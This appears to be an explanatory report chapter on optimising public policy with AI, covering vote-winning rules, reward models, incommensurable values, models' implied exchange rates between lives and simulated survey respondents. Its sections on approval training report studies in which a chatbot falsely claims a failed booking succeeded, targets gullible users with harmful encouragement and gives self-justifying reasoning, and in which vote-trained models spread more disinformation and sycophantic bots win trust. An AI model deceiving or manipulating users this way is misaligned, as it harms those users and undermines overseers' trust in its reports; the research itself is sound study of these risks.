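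To look for a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues recorded thousands of people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A program then tried rules on these virtual players and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

In the final test, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival. They then voted on which rule to use in further rounds, and the result could affect how much real money they took home. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal division, 60.8 percent against the second rule and 54.5 percent against the third. Where the players' starting coins were most unequal, it roughly tied with the third rule. It also won 63.3 percent of the votes against human referees, whom the researchers had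 trained to redistribute the fund and paid for each vote they won.

The winning rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The researchers also trained another program on imaginary players who cared only about their own earnings. When the starting coins were unequal, this program gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped giving, which left less for everyone, and 57.2 percent of people preferred the winning rule.

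The minority had some protection in this game because the rich player could keep her coins, a power that people who lose a real vote often lack. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could let a majority benefit at a minority's expense, and suggest changing the program's objective to prevent this. They also say their results do not support "AI government". They see the method as a way to develop policies, and elected people would then decide whether to carry them out. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews other research that uses machine learning to design auctions and tax policies.

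Votes were a fairly good target in this game because the players had tried both rules and could see within minutes how each affected their earnings. The program also had no way to talk to them, so it could win their votes only by dividing the coins differently.

### Messages trained to win votes

An AI system that writes to voters can win their support without giving them anything in return. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress. Twenty simulated voters, each a language model playing a different character, chose between two statements. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning statements, and the other also taught them to predict the reasons the voters gave.

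The table compares each model before and after training. The vote gain is how far above 50 percent the trained model's vote share was when it competed with its untrained version. Another language model judged whether the statements contained disinformation or populist rhetoric, such as claims that a dangerous enemy threatens ordinary people.

| Model and training | Vote gain, in percentage points | Disinformation | Populist rhetoric |
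|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning statements | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, statements and reasons | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, winning statements | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, statements and reasons | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

Disinformation increased in every row, although the models had instructions to be truthful. The paper's abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. Llama's own rise was 26.2 percent, or 1.3 percentage points. In a campaign of 10,000 statements, about 640 would contain disinformation instead of about 510.

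The voters in the experiment were simulated, so real voters might respond differently. El and Zou tested human reactions only to product descriptions, where people preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 percent of 925 choices. Training for approval did not always increase falsehood. When the researchers trained the models to write popular social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 percent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 percent for Llama. But if voters see only the statements and cannot check them, an appealing false claim wins as easily as a true one.

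### Models trained on users' approval

Companies that run chatbots can also train them on user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects by training a language model on ratings from simulated users.

In one task, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error. Users could not see what had happened in the booking system, and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error. The chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

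In another task, users asked for advice about personal problems such as drug use. The researchers designed a few of these users to be gullible and likely to reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving the others sensible advice. An average satisfaction score would not reveal this, and standard tests for flattery and abusive language often missed it too.

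Williams and colleagues tried to correct this by adding safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some cases, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. When the researchers let the trained models write out their reasoning, that reasoning often justified whatever training had rewarded. This supports Brunnermeier's concern in one respect, because a plain-English explanation may not describe what produced the decision.

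The researchers wrote the gullible users' responses into the simulation, so the experiment does not show how many real people would respond this way. But experiments with real participants show that flattery can increase trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which people talked to a sycophantic chatbot (one that tells users what they want to hear) about a conflict, or read its replies. They trusted it more than a chatbot that did not flatter them and were more likely to say they would use it again, even though it made them less willing to repair the conflict. Their willingness was 28 percent lower in the experiment with a hypothetical chat and 10 percent lower in the one with a live chat.

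### Earning trust and causing it

A central bank earns trust when people trust it because it is reliable and would trust it less if it became unreliable. Better forecasts can increase trust, but so can flattery or hiding a mistake, neither of which earns it. A poll measures the increase in trust but not what caused it.

If a program's only target is approval, it will use whichever method raises approval with the least time and effort. A central bank might need years to improve its forecasts, but could send every household a reassuring personal message within a week. If both raised approval by two points, the program would choose the messages. It is fine for a central bank to explain itself if it gives people true reasons that they or others can check. The problem is choosing words for their effect on approval, whether or not they are true.

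Preventing the program from communicating with the public would remove the easiest way to gain trust, but others would remain. The players in the DeepMind game experienced the full effect of a rule before they voted, but the effects of monetary policy arrive at different times. A cut in interest rates can make loans cheaper within weeks, while any inflation it causes may take a year or more to appear. A program rewarded for next month's approval rating could therefore cut rates too far and score well until prices rose. Measuring approval over several years would help, but many other events would also affect approval in that time, making it hard to tell how much was due to the interest rate.

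A central bank can still use polls as evidence. If trust falls suddenly among people with variable-rate mortgages, officials can ask them why and may discover a harm that the bank's data had missed. The poll is less useful once approval becomes the program's target, because the program may have raised trust without fixing the problem.

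## Whether all values fit on one scale

A system trained to win approval and one built to minimise a loss function both give every policy a single number and choose the policy with the best one. Designers may struggle to find the right number, as the disputes over λ showed. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that no right number exists for certain decisions.

### What a single number assumes

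In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one function can represent a person's preferences. The preferences must meet four conditions, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains with everyday examples.

The preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana is indifferent, but someone who cannot say how justice compares with mercy has incomplete preferences. The preferences must also be transitive, so that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

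The other two conditions concern gambles. Independence means that a person who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Continuity rules out absolute priorities, as an example below shows.

If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function *u* such that

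*p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*]

where *p* and *q* are gambles and E*ₚ*[*u*] is the average value of *u* under gamble *p*. If the preferences break any of the conditions, no such function exists.

A public body can break the transitivity condition even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three councillors rank a clinic, a school and a library. The first ranks them clinic, school, library; the second ranks them school, library, clinic; and the third ranks them library, clinic, school. By two votes to one, the council prefers the clinic to the school, the school to the library, and the library to the clinic. No function that gives each option a single score can match these votes, because it would have to score the clinic higher than itself.

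### A small improvement that settles nothing

The best-known argument against completeness comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. He imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. The philosopher Ruth Chang called this the small-improvement argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

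The argument also applies to the road through the old burial ground. A straight road would save drivers 20,000 hours a year, but the builders would have to move 40 graves. A detour would save 5,000 hours and leave the graves alone. After studying both plans, the councillors cannot say that either is better. An engineer then finds a junction design that would save another 100 hours on the straight road. Everyone agrees that this improves the straight-road plan, but the councillors still cannot say whether it is better or worse than the detour.

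If the original plans had been equally good, the extra 100 hours would have made the improved road better than the detour. So neither original plan was better than the other, and they were not equally good either. No single function can reproduce these judgements, because it would have to give the two original plans the same score and the improved road a higher one, which would put the improved road above the detour.

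Some philosophers reply that one plan is better but the councillors do not know which. Others, including John Broome, say the difficulty comes from vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and "better" may have borderline cases too. Chang thinks the options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, worked in such different fields that it would be wrong to call them equally creative, yet neither was less creative than the other.

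To show that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable in creativity, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last. The series begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect cannot make comparison impossible, so she concludes that everyone in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart. Other philosophers have disputed this argument.

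The remedy depends on the explanation. If the councillors lack information, they should look for more. If "better" is vague, they may have to draw a line. If the plans are on a par, neither remedy will show them which to choose. The small-improvement argument cannot establish which explanation is correct, because councillors who only lacked information could give the same answers. But in all three cases, a program with one function would rank the plans more precisely than the councillors can.

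### Absolute priority

People sometimes give one value absolute priority over another. A transport authority might always choose the safer of two plans, however small the difference, and consider comfort only if the plans are equally safe. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function can represent such preferences with real numbers when the first value varies continuously. The economist Mark Dean gives a short proof in his lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose safety can be any real number *s* and comfort is either 1 or 2. If such a function *u* existed, *u*(*s*, 1) and *u*(*s*, 2) would have a gap between them at every level of safety. The gaps could not overlap, because every plan at a higher level of safety beats every plan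 at a lower one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But all the fractions fit in an endless list, and no such list can contain all the real numbers.

The proof is less of an obstacle in practice than it may seem, because Dean also shows that a function always exists when the options can be listed, and a computer can store only finitely many. For example, if safety comes in whole points and comfort runs from 0 to 100, a program can multiply safety by 1,000 and add comfort, so that one point of safety always outweighs any difference in comfort.

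When outcomes are uncertain, no finite penalty will make a program that averages over them refuse every risk, because a large enough benefit always outweighs a small enough risk. Suppose the program gives a faster road 10 points for convenience and subtracts 1,000 points for a death. It will accept the road whenever the chance of a death is below 1 percent. Raising the penalty to 1,000,000 points only lowers that threshold to 1 in 100,000.

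Most people would not want safety to have absolute priority, since almost every road carries some risk of death. Absolute priority makes more sense for avoiding acts that an authority can simply refrain from, such as choosing people by their religion. A constraint can rule out such acts.

### Several functions that must all agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that people may be unable to compare some options. They suggested that a theory without completeness would need a utility with many dimensions, but they did not develop it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out one version. They replace the single function with a set of functions *U*, and the rule becomes

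*p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in *U*

If the functions disagree about two options, the rule does not rank them. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set of functions exists for any transitive preferences that satisfy independence and a form of continuity, provided the possible outcomes meet a technical condition.

In the road example, suppose the councillors think sparing a grave is worth between 100 and 1,000 hours of driving a year, but cannot narrow the range. Each function then subtracts a different number of hours for every grave moved. The table adds a second detour that cuts across a corner of the burial ground.

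| Plan | Hours saved | Graves moved | Score at 100 hours a grave | Score at 1,000 hours a grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 20,000 | 40 | 16,000 | −20,000 |
| Straight road, better junction | 20,100 | 40 | 16,100 | −19,900 |
| Detour | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Detour across the corner | 4,000 | 10 | 3,000 | −6,000 |

Every function in the range ranks the plan with the better junction above the original straight road, and the full detour above the detour that cuts the corner. Some functions rank the better junction above the full detour and others rank it below, so a system that followed the rule would reject the original road and the detour that cuts the corner, and leave the other two plans for the council. It would make the same judgements as the councillors in the small-improvement argument.

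The rule can rank two lotteries even when it cannot rank their results on either heads or tails. Suppose one lottery gives the council the straight road with the better junction on heads and a slightly improved detour on tails. Another gives it the original detour on heads and the original straight road on tails. The council cannot say which lottery has the better result on heads, or which has the better result on tails. Yet every function gives the first lottery the higher average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Caspar Hare also thinks that people should choose the improved lottery in such cases.

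A set of functions can also describe a group. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, compares such a set to a coalition that prefers one option to another only when no member objects. A central bank committee could use one to rule out interest rates that no member would support given their priorities, and then argue about the rest.

The method has drawbacks. Evren points out that the set may contain infinitely many functions even when there are few possible outcomes, which can make the best options very hard to calculate. The range also has precise ends, and councillors who cannot put an exact value on a grave may find it just as hard to say why sparing one is worth at most 1,000 hours instead of 1,100. And because the theorem still assumes continuity, a set of functions cannot represent an absolute priority when outcomes are uncertain.

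### Whether one reward is enough

In machine learning, the debate is about the rewards in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the program that learned an interest-rate rule. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In 2021, Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. They acknowledged that people have several objectives, but said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

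Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score as follows out of 10.

| Policy | Stable prices | Jobs | Total with weight *w* on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 10*w* |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *w*) |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If *w* is at least one half, the first policy scores 5 or more. If *w* is less than one half, the second policy scores more than 5. The third policy always scores 4, so no choice of weights will select it. People may still want it, because each of the others sacrifices one value completely.

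A defender of weighted sums could suggest alternating between the first two policies, which would average 5 on both values and beat the compromise. Alternating works well for decisions that recur and whose effects even out. It does not help much if a year without jobs does lasting damage, or if the decision happens only once.

The example shows what is wrong with adding up weighted scores, but it does not rule out ranking policies by a single number. A program that judged each policy by its lower score would choose the third policy. The central bank's quadratic loss with equal weights would also rank it first. The third policy misses a perfect 10 by 6 points on each value, for a loss of 6² + 6² = 72, while each of the others misses by 10 points on one value, for a loss of 10² = 100.

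Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make a system easier to redirect. A system that learns separately how its actions affect prices and jobs can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, while one trained only on the combined reward may have to learn again. That flexibility would help a central bank when public concern shifts from jobs to inflation, as it did after 2019.

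### Which goals a reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the system's latest experience. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward. They also gave efficient methods for checking whether a task has a suitable Markov reward and constructing one if it does.

Some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards. Suppose a planning program will put one building in each of two towns, and the council wants one clinic and one school but does not mind which town gets which. Let *c*₁ and *s*₁ be the rewards for a clinic or a school in the first town, and *c*₂ and *s*₂ the rewards in the second. The two acceptable plans earn *c*₁ + *s*₂ and *s*₁ + *c*₂. Each would have to earn more than both *c*₁ + *c*₂ (two clinics) and *s*₁ + *s*₂ (two schools). That is impossible, because the two acceptable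 plans together contain the same four rewards as the two unacceptable ones.

The designer could solve this by letting the second reward depend on what the program built in the first town. The designer could also use two rewards, one counting clinics and the other schools, and require at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of rewards can pick out any set of acceptable policies, as long as each policy prescribes a definite action in every situation.

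Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that depend on how much risk the system takes, and those they call modal, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Keeping a policy reversible, even if nobody ever reverses it, is a modal task. They found that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks of each kind, though they outline special algorithms for some of them.

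Bowling and colleagues identified exactly which goals a single Markov reward can express. The goals must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, about time. Suppose a country has equal chances of a good decade and a bad one, and must add a year of recession before one of them. In the simplest case, where later events count as much as earlier ones, the fifth condition requires that it not matter which decade the recession precedes. Someone who thinks a recession is worse for people who are about to have a bad decade would reject this condition, and no Markov reward of this simple kind could express her view.

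If a goal meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, a reward that depends on everything that has happened so far can still represent it. Tracking that history may require more memory than a real system has, but this is an engineering problem. More memory does not help when people cannot compare two outcomes, or when they give one value absolute priority over another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that the idea of a single reward has led to much successful research, but points out that such a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

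### Whether every choice implies a price

Many economists would say that this debate makes little practical difference, because the council has to build one road or the other. If it chooses the detour, it gives up 15,000 hours a year to spare 40 graves, so it has valued each grave at no less than 375 hours a year. A designer might as well write that value down, where people can see and dispute it.

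The argument is most persuasive when an institution makes many such choices. Suppose the council builds the detour, but in a second town it moves 40 graves to save drivers 2,000 hours a year, or 50 hours a grave. If it had done the opposite in both towns, it would have moved the same number of graves and saved drivers another 13,000 hours a year. Valuing a grave at the same number of hours in both towns would have prevented this loss.

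But this argument treats a grave in one town as a replacement for a grave in the other. The families in the first town gain nothing from the graves spared in the second, and someone who rejects a common price for graves will probably also reject the swap. The argument works better for things that are interchangeable, such as small reductions in the risk of death for road users in general. A council that pays far more to prevent a death on one road than on another could probably save more lives by moving some of that money to the second road.

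The price is also only what an observer infers from the decision. The councillors may have voted for the detour because they had promised the families, or to break a deadlock. Raz describes a person who is indignant at being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion. He does not think that turning down the offer shows companionship to be worth more than the money, because then anyone who accepted would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incommensurability depend on social conventions, but it explains why some families would find any price for their relatives' graves offensive.

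Dubra and colleagues give a mathematical version of this reply. They show that when preferences are incomplete in the way they describe, a single function can still respect every clear preference. A program that maximises this function will never choose an option that is clearly worse than another. But nobody can recover the original preferences from the function. An observer who saw only the scores at 100 hours a grave could not tell that the councillors were sure about the detour across the corner and torn about the straight road. A program can therefore use an exchange rate to reach a decision, but that does not make the rate the council's judgement.

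Incomplete preferences can also lead to bad sequences of choices. The council might choose the detour over the straight road with the better junction. A year later, it might reopen the question and choose the original straight road over the detour. It was torn both times, so each choice seems permissible, but it ends up with a worse road than one it turned down. Broome answers that choosing the detour over the better straight road also means choosing it over every worse version of that road. The council may change its mind, but only if it disowns the earlier decision. A program could follow the same rule by recording the options it has rejected.

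### Handing hard choices back to people

In The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), a report on one of her lectures, Chang objects that present systems always judge one option to be better than another, worse or equally good. She wants designers to build systems that can recognise a fourth possibility and, in those cases, leave the choice to a person. She calls this the parity model, and the UK's public research funder is funding its development through an AI safety grant, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

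A system could not treat options on a par as ties. A small improvement to one of two tied plans breaks the tie, but two plans on a par remain on a par after a small improvement to one of them. Chang also rejects tossing a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that the options themselves rule out choosing at random when they are on a par, but not when people are uncertain or cannot compare them at all. She thinks people facing options on a par should instead commit to one, which gives them a reason to stick to it. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that forcing a ranking on such options distorts human values, and that a system acting on the distortion at scale becomes misaligned. She accepts that redesigning AI to avoid this would be expensive.

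The system would first have to identify which choices are hard. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that systems that optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options. For example, suppose a program lists every plan that no other plan beats on all counts. The list would include both a road that moved 40 graves to save a single hour and a plan to build nothing, because each is better in one respect, but few people would find that choice hard. A set of functions does better, since every function in the councillors' range would reject this road. But when the functions disagree, the system could not tell whether the plans are on a par or the councillors only lack information.

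Wang also argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. Much depends on the number of decisions. The Fed's committee sets interest rates about eight times a year and could consider every hard choice itself. But health-care algorithms score 200 million people each year, and if only 1 percent of them were hard cases, staff would have to decide 2 million cases.

Chang's account fits personal decisions best, because someone who commits to a career as a clarinettist will live with the result herself. When a central bank commits to lowering inflation even though people will lose their jobs, those people haven't made that commitment.

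## Values stated in words: what language models add

Someone using an ordinary optimising program has to express every value as a term, a weight or a constraint. A language model can also take instructions in plain words. A central bank could ask one to draft a public letter about a rise in interest rates that is fair to people who may lose their jobs. The bank would not need to supply a formula for fairness, because the model has learned from a vast amount of text how people use the word.

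Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that people cannot program most of their values explicitly. Even if a shopper listed 24 things that mattered to her in a product, she could not score each one precisely, or say whether sustainability matters one and a half times or three times as much as safety. People also rely on many values without noticing, so they cannot list them, but a language model can absorb them from what people write.

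Heylighen offers an argument and no experiments. If he is right, designers can include such values by stating them in words, but they can't look up how much "fair" counts in an instruction the way they can read λ in a formula. In the simulated rate-setting committees, for instance, rewording the mandate changed the interest rate far less than replacing some of the members, which nobody could have predicted from the instructions.

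A model's response to a word like "fair" also depends on how its developers trained it. They usually collect judgements of its answers and turn those judgements into numbers.

### How judgements become a score

Suppose a language model has drafted two versions of the central bank's letter. Letter A is warm and easy to read but does not mention unemployment. Letter B says plainly that some people will lose their jobs. The developers show both letters to ten judges, and seven prefer A.

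The developers use such choices to train a **reward model**, a second model that gives each answer a score, *r*. A formula links the scores to the judges' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ (sigma) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. To match the seven judges out of ten, the reward model has to score letter A about 0.85 higher than letter B. Training adjusts the scores until they fit thousands of such comparisons as closely as possible. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

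Every answer now has a score, though no judge had to supply a number. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to both would leave the probability unchanged. The scores can therefore show that one letter is better than another, but not whether either is fair enough to send.

The scores also don't show why judges disagree. A difference of 0.85 could mean that seven judges firmly prefer A and three, who have been unemployed themselves, firmly prefer B. It could also mean that all ten find the letters about equally good and lean slightly towards A. The first case is a conflict between groups, while the second is closer to chance.

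Training can then remove the minority's view altogether. A model that only maximised its score would write letters like A every time, not seven times out of ten. Developers often reduce this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Choosing the judges also works like choosing a weight, because letter B would have won if six of the ten had been unemployed and had shared the minority's view.

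Scores also lose information when votes form a cycle, as the three councillors' votes on a clinic, a school and a library did. The scores that best fit those votes are all equal, so a reward model would predict an even split on every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the council had no preference, even though it voted the same way every time it compared a given pair.

### Rubrics and written principles

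Developers can avoid some of this vagueness with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. A grader, often another language model, reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. A rubric for the central bank's letter might give 2 points for saying that people will lose their jobs, 1 for plain English and 1 for explaining who made the decision. Suppose both letters explain who made the decision, but letter A leaves out the job losses and letter B is clumsily written. B then gets 3 points and A gets 2. If plain English were worth 3 points instead, A would win 4 to 3.

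The points are weights that people can read and dispute. But adding them up lets good writing make up for a serious omission. The developers can prevent this by failing any letter that leaves out the job losses, which turns that criterion into a constraint. A criterion such as "treats borrowers and savers fairly" still leaves the hard judgement to the grader.

Developers can also replace the judges with written principles. They might write "choose the answer that is more honest about possible harm" and have a language model compare pairs of answers by that standard. If the model gives answer B an 80 percent chance of being better than answer A, the developers can train a reward model to match that figure, which requires scoring B about 1.4 higher than A.

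The public can read such principles, and an AI judge can compare far more answers than people could. But principles conflict. A second principle might be to choose the kinder answer, which could be letter A. Unless the developers say which principle comes first, the AI judge settles the conflict separately for each pair of answers, and its choices imply a trade-off between honesty and kindness that nobody decided on.

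### Recognising a value and acting on it

A system can recognise that a value is at stake, describe it well and still not act on it, so each ability needs its own test. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) deals with the first two. In one part of the study, annotators read about an action and the values, rights and duties that a language model had linked to it. They could tick a box if something was missing and write a few words about it.

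A model that does well on such a test could help a committee notice a value it has omitted. The model would not need to assign the value a weight, because the committee could decide how much it should count.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) separates ranking an outcome from working towards it. The researchers first estimated how each model ranked outcomes from its choices between pairs. They then gave the model a task and told it what consequence its work would have. Other language models compared the results without knowing the promised consequences. The work was no better when the model ranked the consequence highly. The researchers designed their comparisons to rule out insensitive tasks or judges as the reason for finding no difference.

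This is reassuring if a model ranks outcomes in an objectionable way, but it also means a model's stated preference for fairness is weak evidence that it will try to be fair.

Acting on a value is hardest when it conflicts with another goal. The campaign-writing models described earlier had instructions to be truthful, but they produced more disinformation when the researchers trained them to win votes.

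### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers have also looked for trade-offs that nobody deliberately gave a model. *Utility Engineering* (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". It then fitted scores to the choices, much as developers do with human judges' choices when they train a reward model.

Some outcomes consisted of a number of units of something, such as lives in a particular country. For each kind of outcome *X*, the researchers fitted a curve based on the logarithm of the number of units, *N*, which we can write as

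*U*_X(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Suppose *a* is 1 for two countries, and *b* is 0 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Because ln 2 is about 0.69, one life in the second country then scores the same as two lives in the first, an exchange rate of two to one.

By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The researchers call such results morally concerning. A health ministry that asked the model how to divide a budget between countries would have no reason to suspect that the model might favour some of them.

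But the method can turn a slight tendency into a large exchange rate. When both countries have the same *a*, the rate is e raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. If the difference in *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 1, one life in the favored country counts as about 1.2 lives in the other. If *a* is only 0.1, because the model's choices barely depend on the number of lives, the same difference makes one life count as more than seven. Part of an alarming figure may therefore arise because the number of lives has too little effect on the model's choices.

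The results also depend on whether the model reasons before answering and on how the question is worded. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, an online discussion of later tests, quotes Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind *Utility Engineering*, as saying that letting the models reason first brings the exchange rates "much closer to 1". A commenter concludes that the effect disappears entirely in reasoning models, which goes further than Mazeika's statement. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities also became much weaker when a critic reworded the question.

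More ordinary trade-offs also shift with the language of the prompt. *Cash or Comfort* (2025) tested how much compensation a model required to accept an inconvenience to its user. Switching the prompt from English to another language almost always raised the amount, in some cases by a factor of up to about 100. The researchers found no clear sign that the models were adjusting for the cost of living. Meta's model, Llama, hardly reacted to other changes in the prompt but reacted strongly to the change of language.

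Developers have replaced many of the models in these tests since 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a designer cannot assume that a model always trades one value against another at the same rate. A European institution that gave a model the same instructions in several languages might get different trade-offs in each, and would have to test for this before relying on any of them.

### Simulating the public

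A central bank studying how inflation affects people might also prompt a language model to answer survey questions as those people would. This method costs little and can produce answers for years in which nobody ran a survey.

Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) make the strongest case for simulated surveys in *LLM Survey Framework*. They took 200 profiles from an American household survey and had GPT-4.1 answer as each person. A round of 200 answers costs about a dollar, roughly a thousandth of the price of a standard online survey. They then repeated an experiment in which researchers had told real people about past inflation, the Fed's target or its forecast, and measured how their expectations changed. Like the real people, the simulated people reacted more strongly to this information when inflation was low.

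For each type of information, Wu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the size of the reaction and the rate of inflation. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 for the simulation and from 0.13 to 0.87 for people. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling noise in the human survey. Goldfayn Frank (2026), discussing a paper of this kind at an ECB conference, objected to treating lower variation as an advantage. Disagreement about future inflation affects how interest rates influence the economy and changes with inflation, so a simulation that removes this disagreement loses information.

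The model's training data may also cover events after the survey. Wu and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after the survey date, and checked whether the simulated people had heard of events such as the attacks of September 11. None had in August 2001, and all had in October. But later events can still affect a model's forecast even when the simulated people say they haven't heard of them. Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, gave similarly strict instructions and found that models sometimes mentioned later events, and that some models' reasoning revealed extensive leakage.

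In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Bank of England researchers Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) avoided this problem by using a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, before the British inflation surge. They gave the model the profiles of real survey respondents and recent figures for food, restaurant, energy and other prices, then asked how much prices had risen over the past year.

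In February 2023, the simulated people put inflation at 9.4 percent on average, close to the real respondents' average of about 8.6 percent. The official index put it at 9.2 percent. The researchers had set the randomness of the model's answers to match an earlier survey. With that setting, some of the simulated people said prices had fallen, during the worst inflation for decades. These answers helped the simulation match the spread of the real ones, so a simulation can match well overall even when some individual answers are bad. The correlation between real people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts was about zero.

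The table shows the differences between groups in perceived inflation, in percentage points, after adjusting for other characteristics. The model's figures come from its least random setting. The last column gives the difference in the inflation the groups actually experienced, estimated from official statistics.

| Comparison | Real respondents | Model | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64, compared with 16–24 | +5.02 | −0.43 | −0.58 |
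| Homeowners with a mortgage, compared with council tenants | −0.10 | −1.26 | −1.54 |
| Income above £45,000, compared with under £10,000 | −0.30 | −0.74 | −0.68 |
| Women, compared with men | +0.04 | +0.73 | not given |

The model came closer than the respondents to the official estimates for age, housing and income, which would be useful to someone estimating which groups face the highest inflation. But a central bank using the model to learn who felt the surge most would have missed that people in their late fifties thought inflation was five points higher than young people did. It would also have found a difference between men and women that hardly existed in this survey.

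The model's answers about inflation were also inconsistent. In the 2025 version of the paper, Anesti and colleagues changed one group of prices at a time. Food and restaurants make up about 17 percent of the index, but each extra point of inflation in their prices raised the model's answer by 0.68 points, four times what their share implies. Energy prices also had too much influence. Added together, these responses imply that one extra point of inflation in all prices would have raised the model's answer by 1.6 points instead of one. Real respondents also overreact to food prices, but their answers rise by only about 0.3 points.

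GPT-3.5 is now far behind the best models, but later models would spoil the test. When Anesti and colleagues gave GPT models no price data, the average answer was about 3 points higher for each year later that OpenAI released the model. The pattern held even among models with the same official training cutoff, perhaps because later training had exposed them to news of the surge.

In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen newer models on 32 tasks from six American household surveys. The models received each household's own past answers, which makes prediction much easier than predicting from a profile alone. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did best among the language models and came close to a conventional statistical model trained separately on each task. On numerical tasks, its errors were about 12 percent smaller than those from simply predicting no change.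 The models did about as well on data released after their training cutoffs, so memory probably does not explain the results.

Their errors, however, concern behaviour that matters to policy. When the survey asked households how much of a permanent 10 percent rise in income they would spend or donate, the median answer was 5 percent of the extra money. Three leading models predicted 30 to 40 percent. In another task, half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but these models predicted that 94 to 100 percent would be. They also missed every worker who had given up looking for a job. A policymaker who relied on them would overestimate how much a tax cut increases spending and overlook people who leave the workforce.

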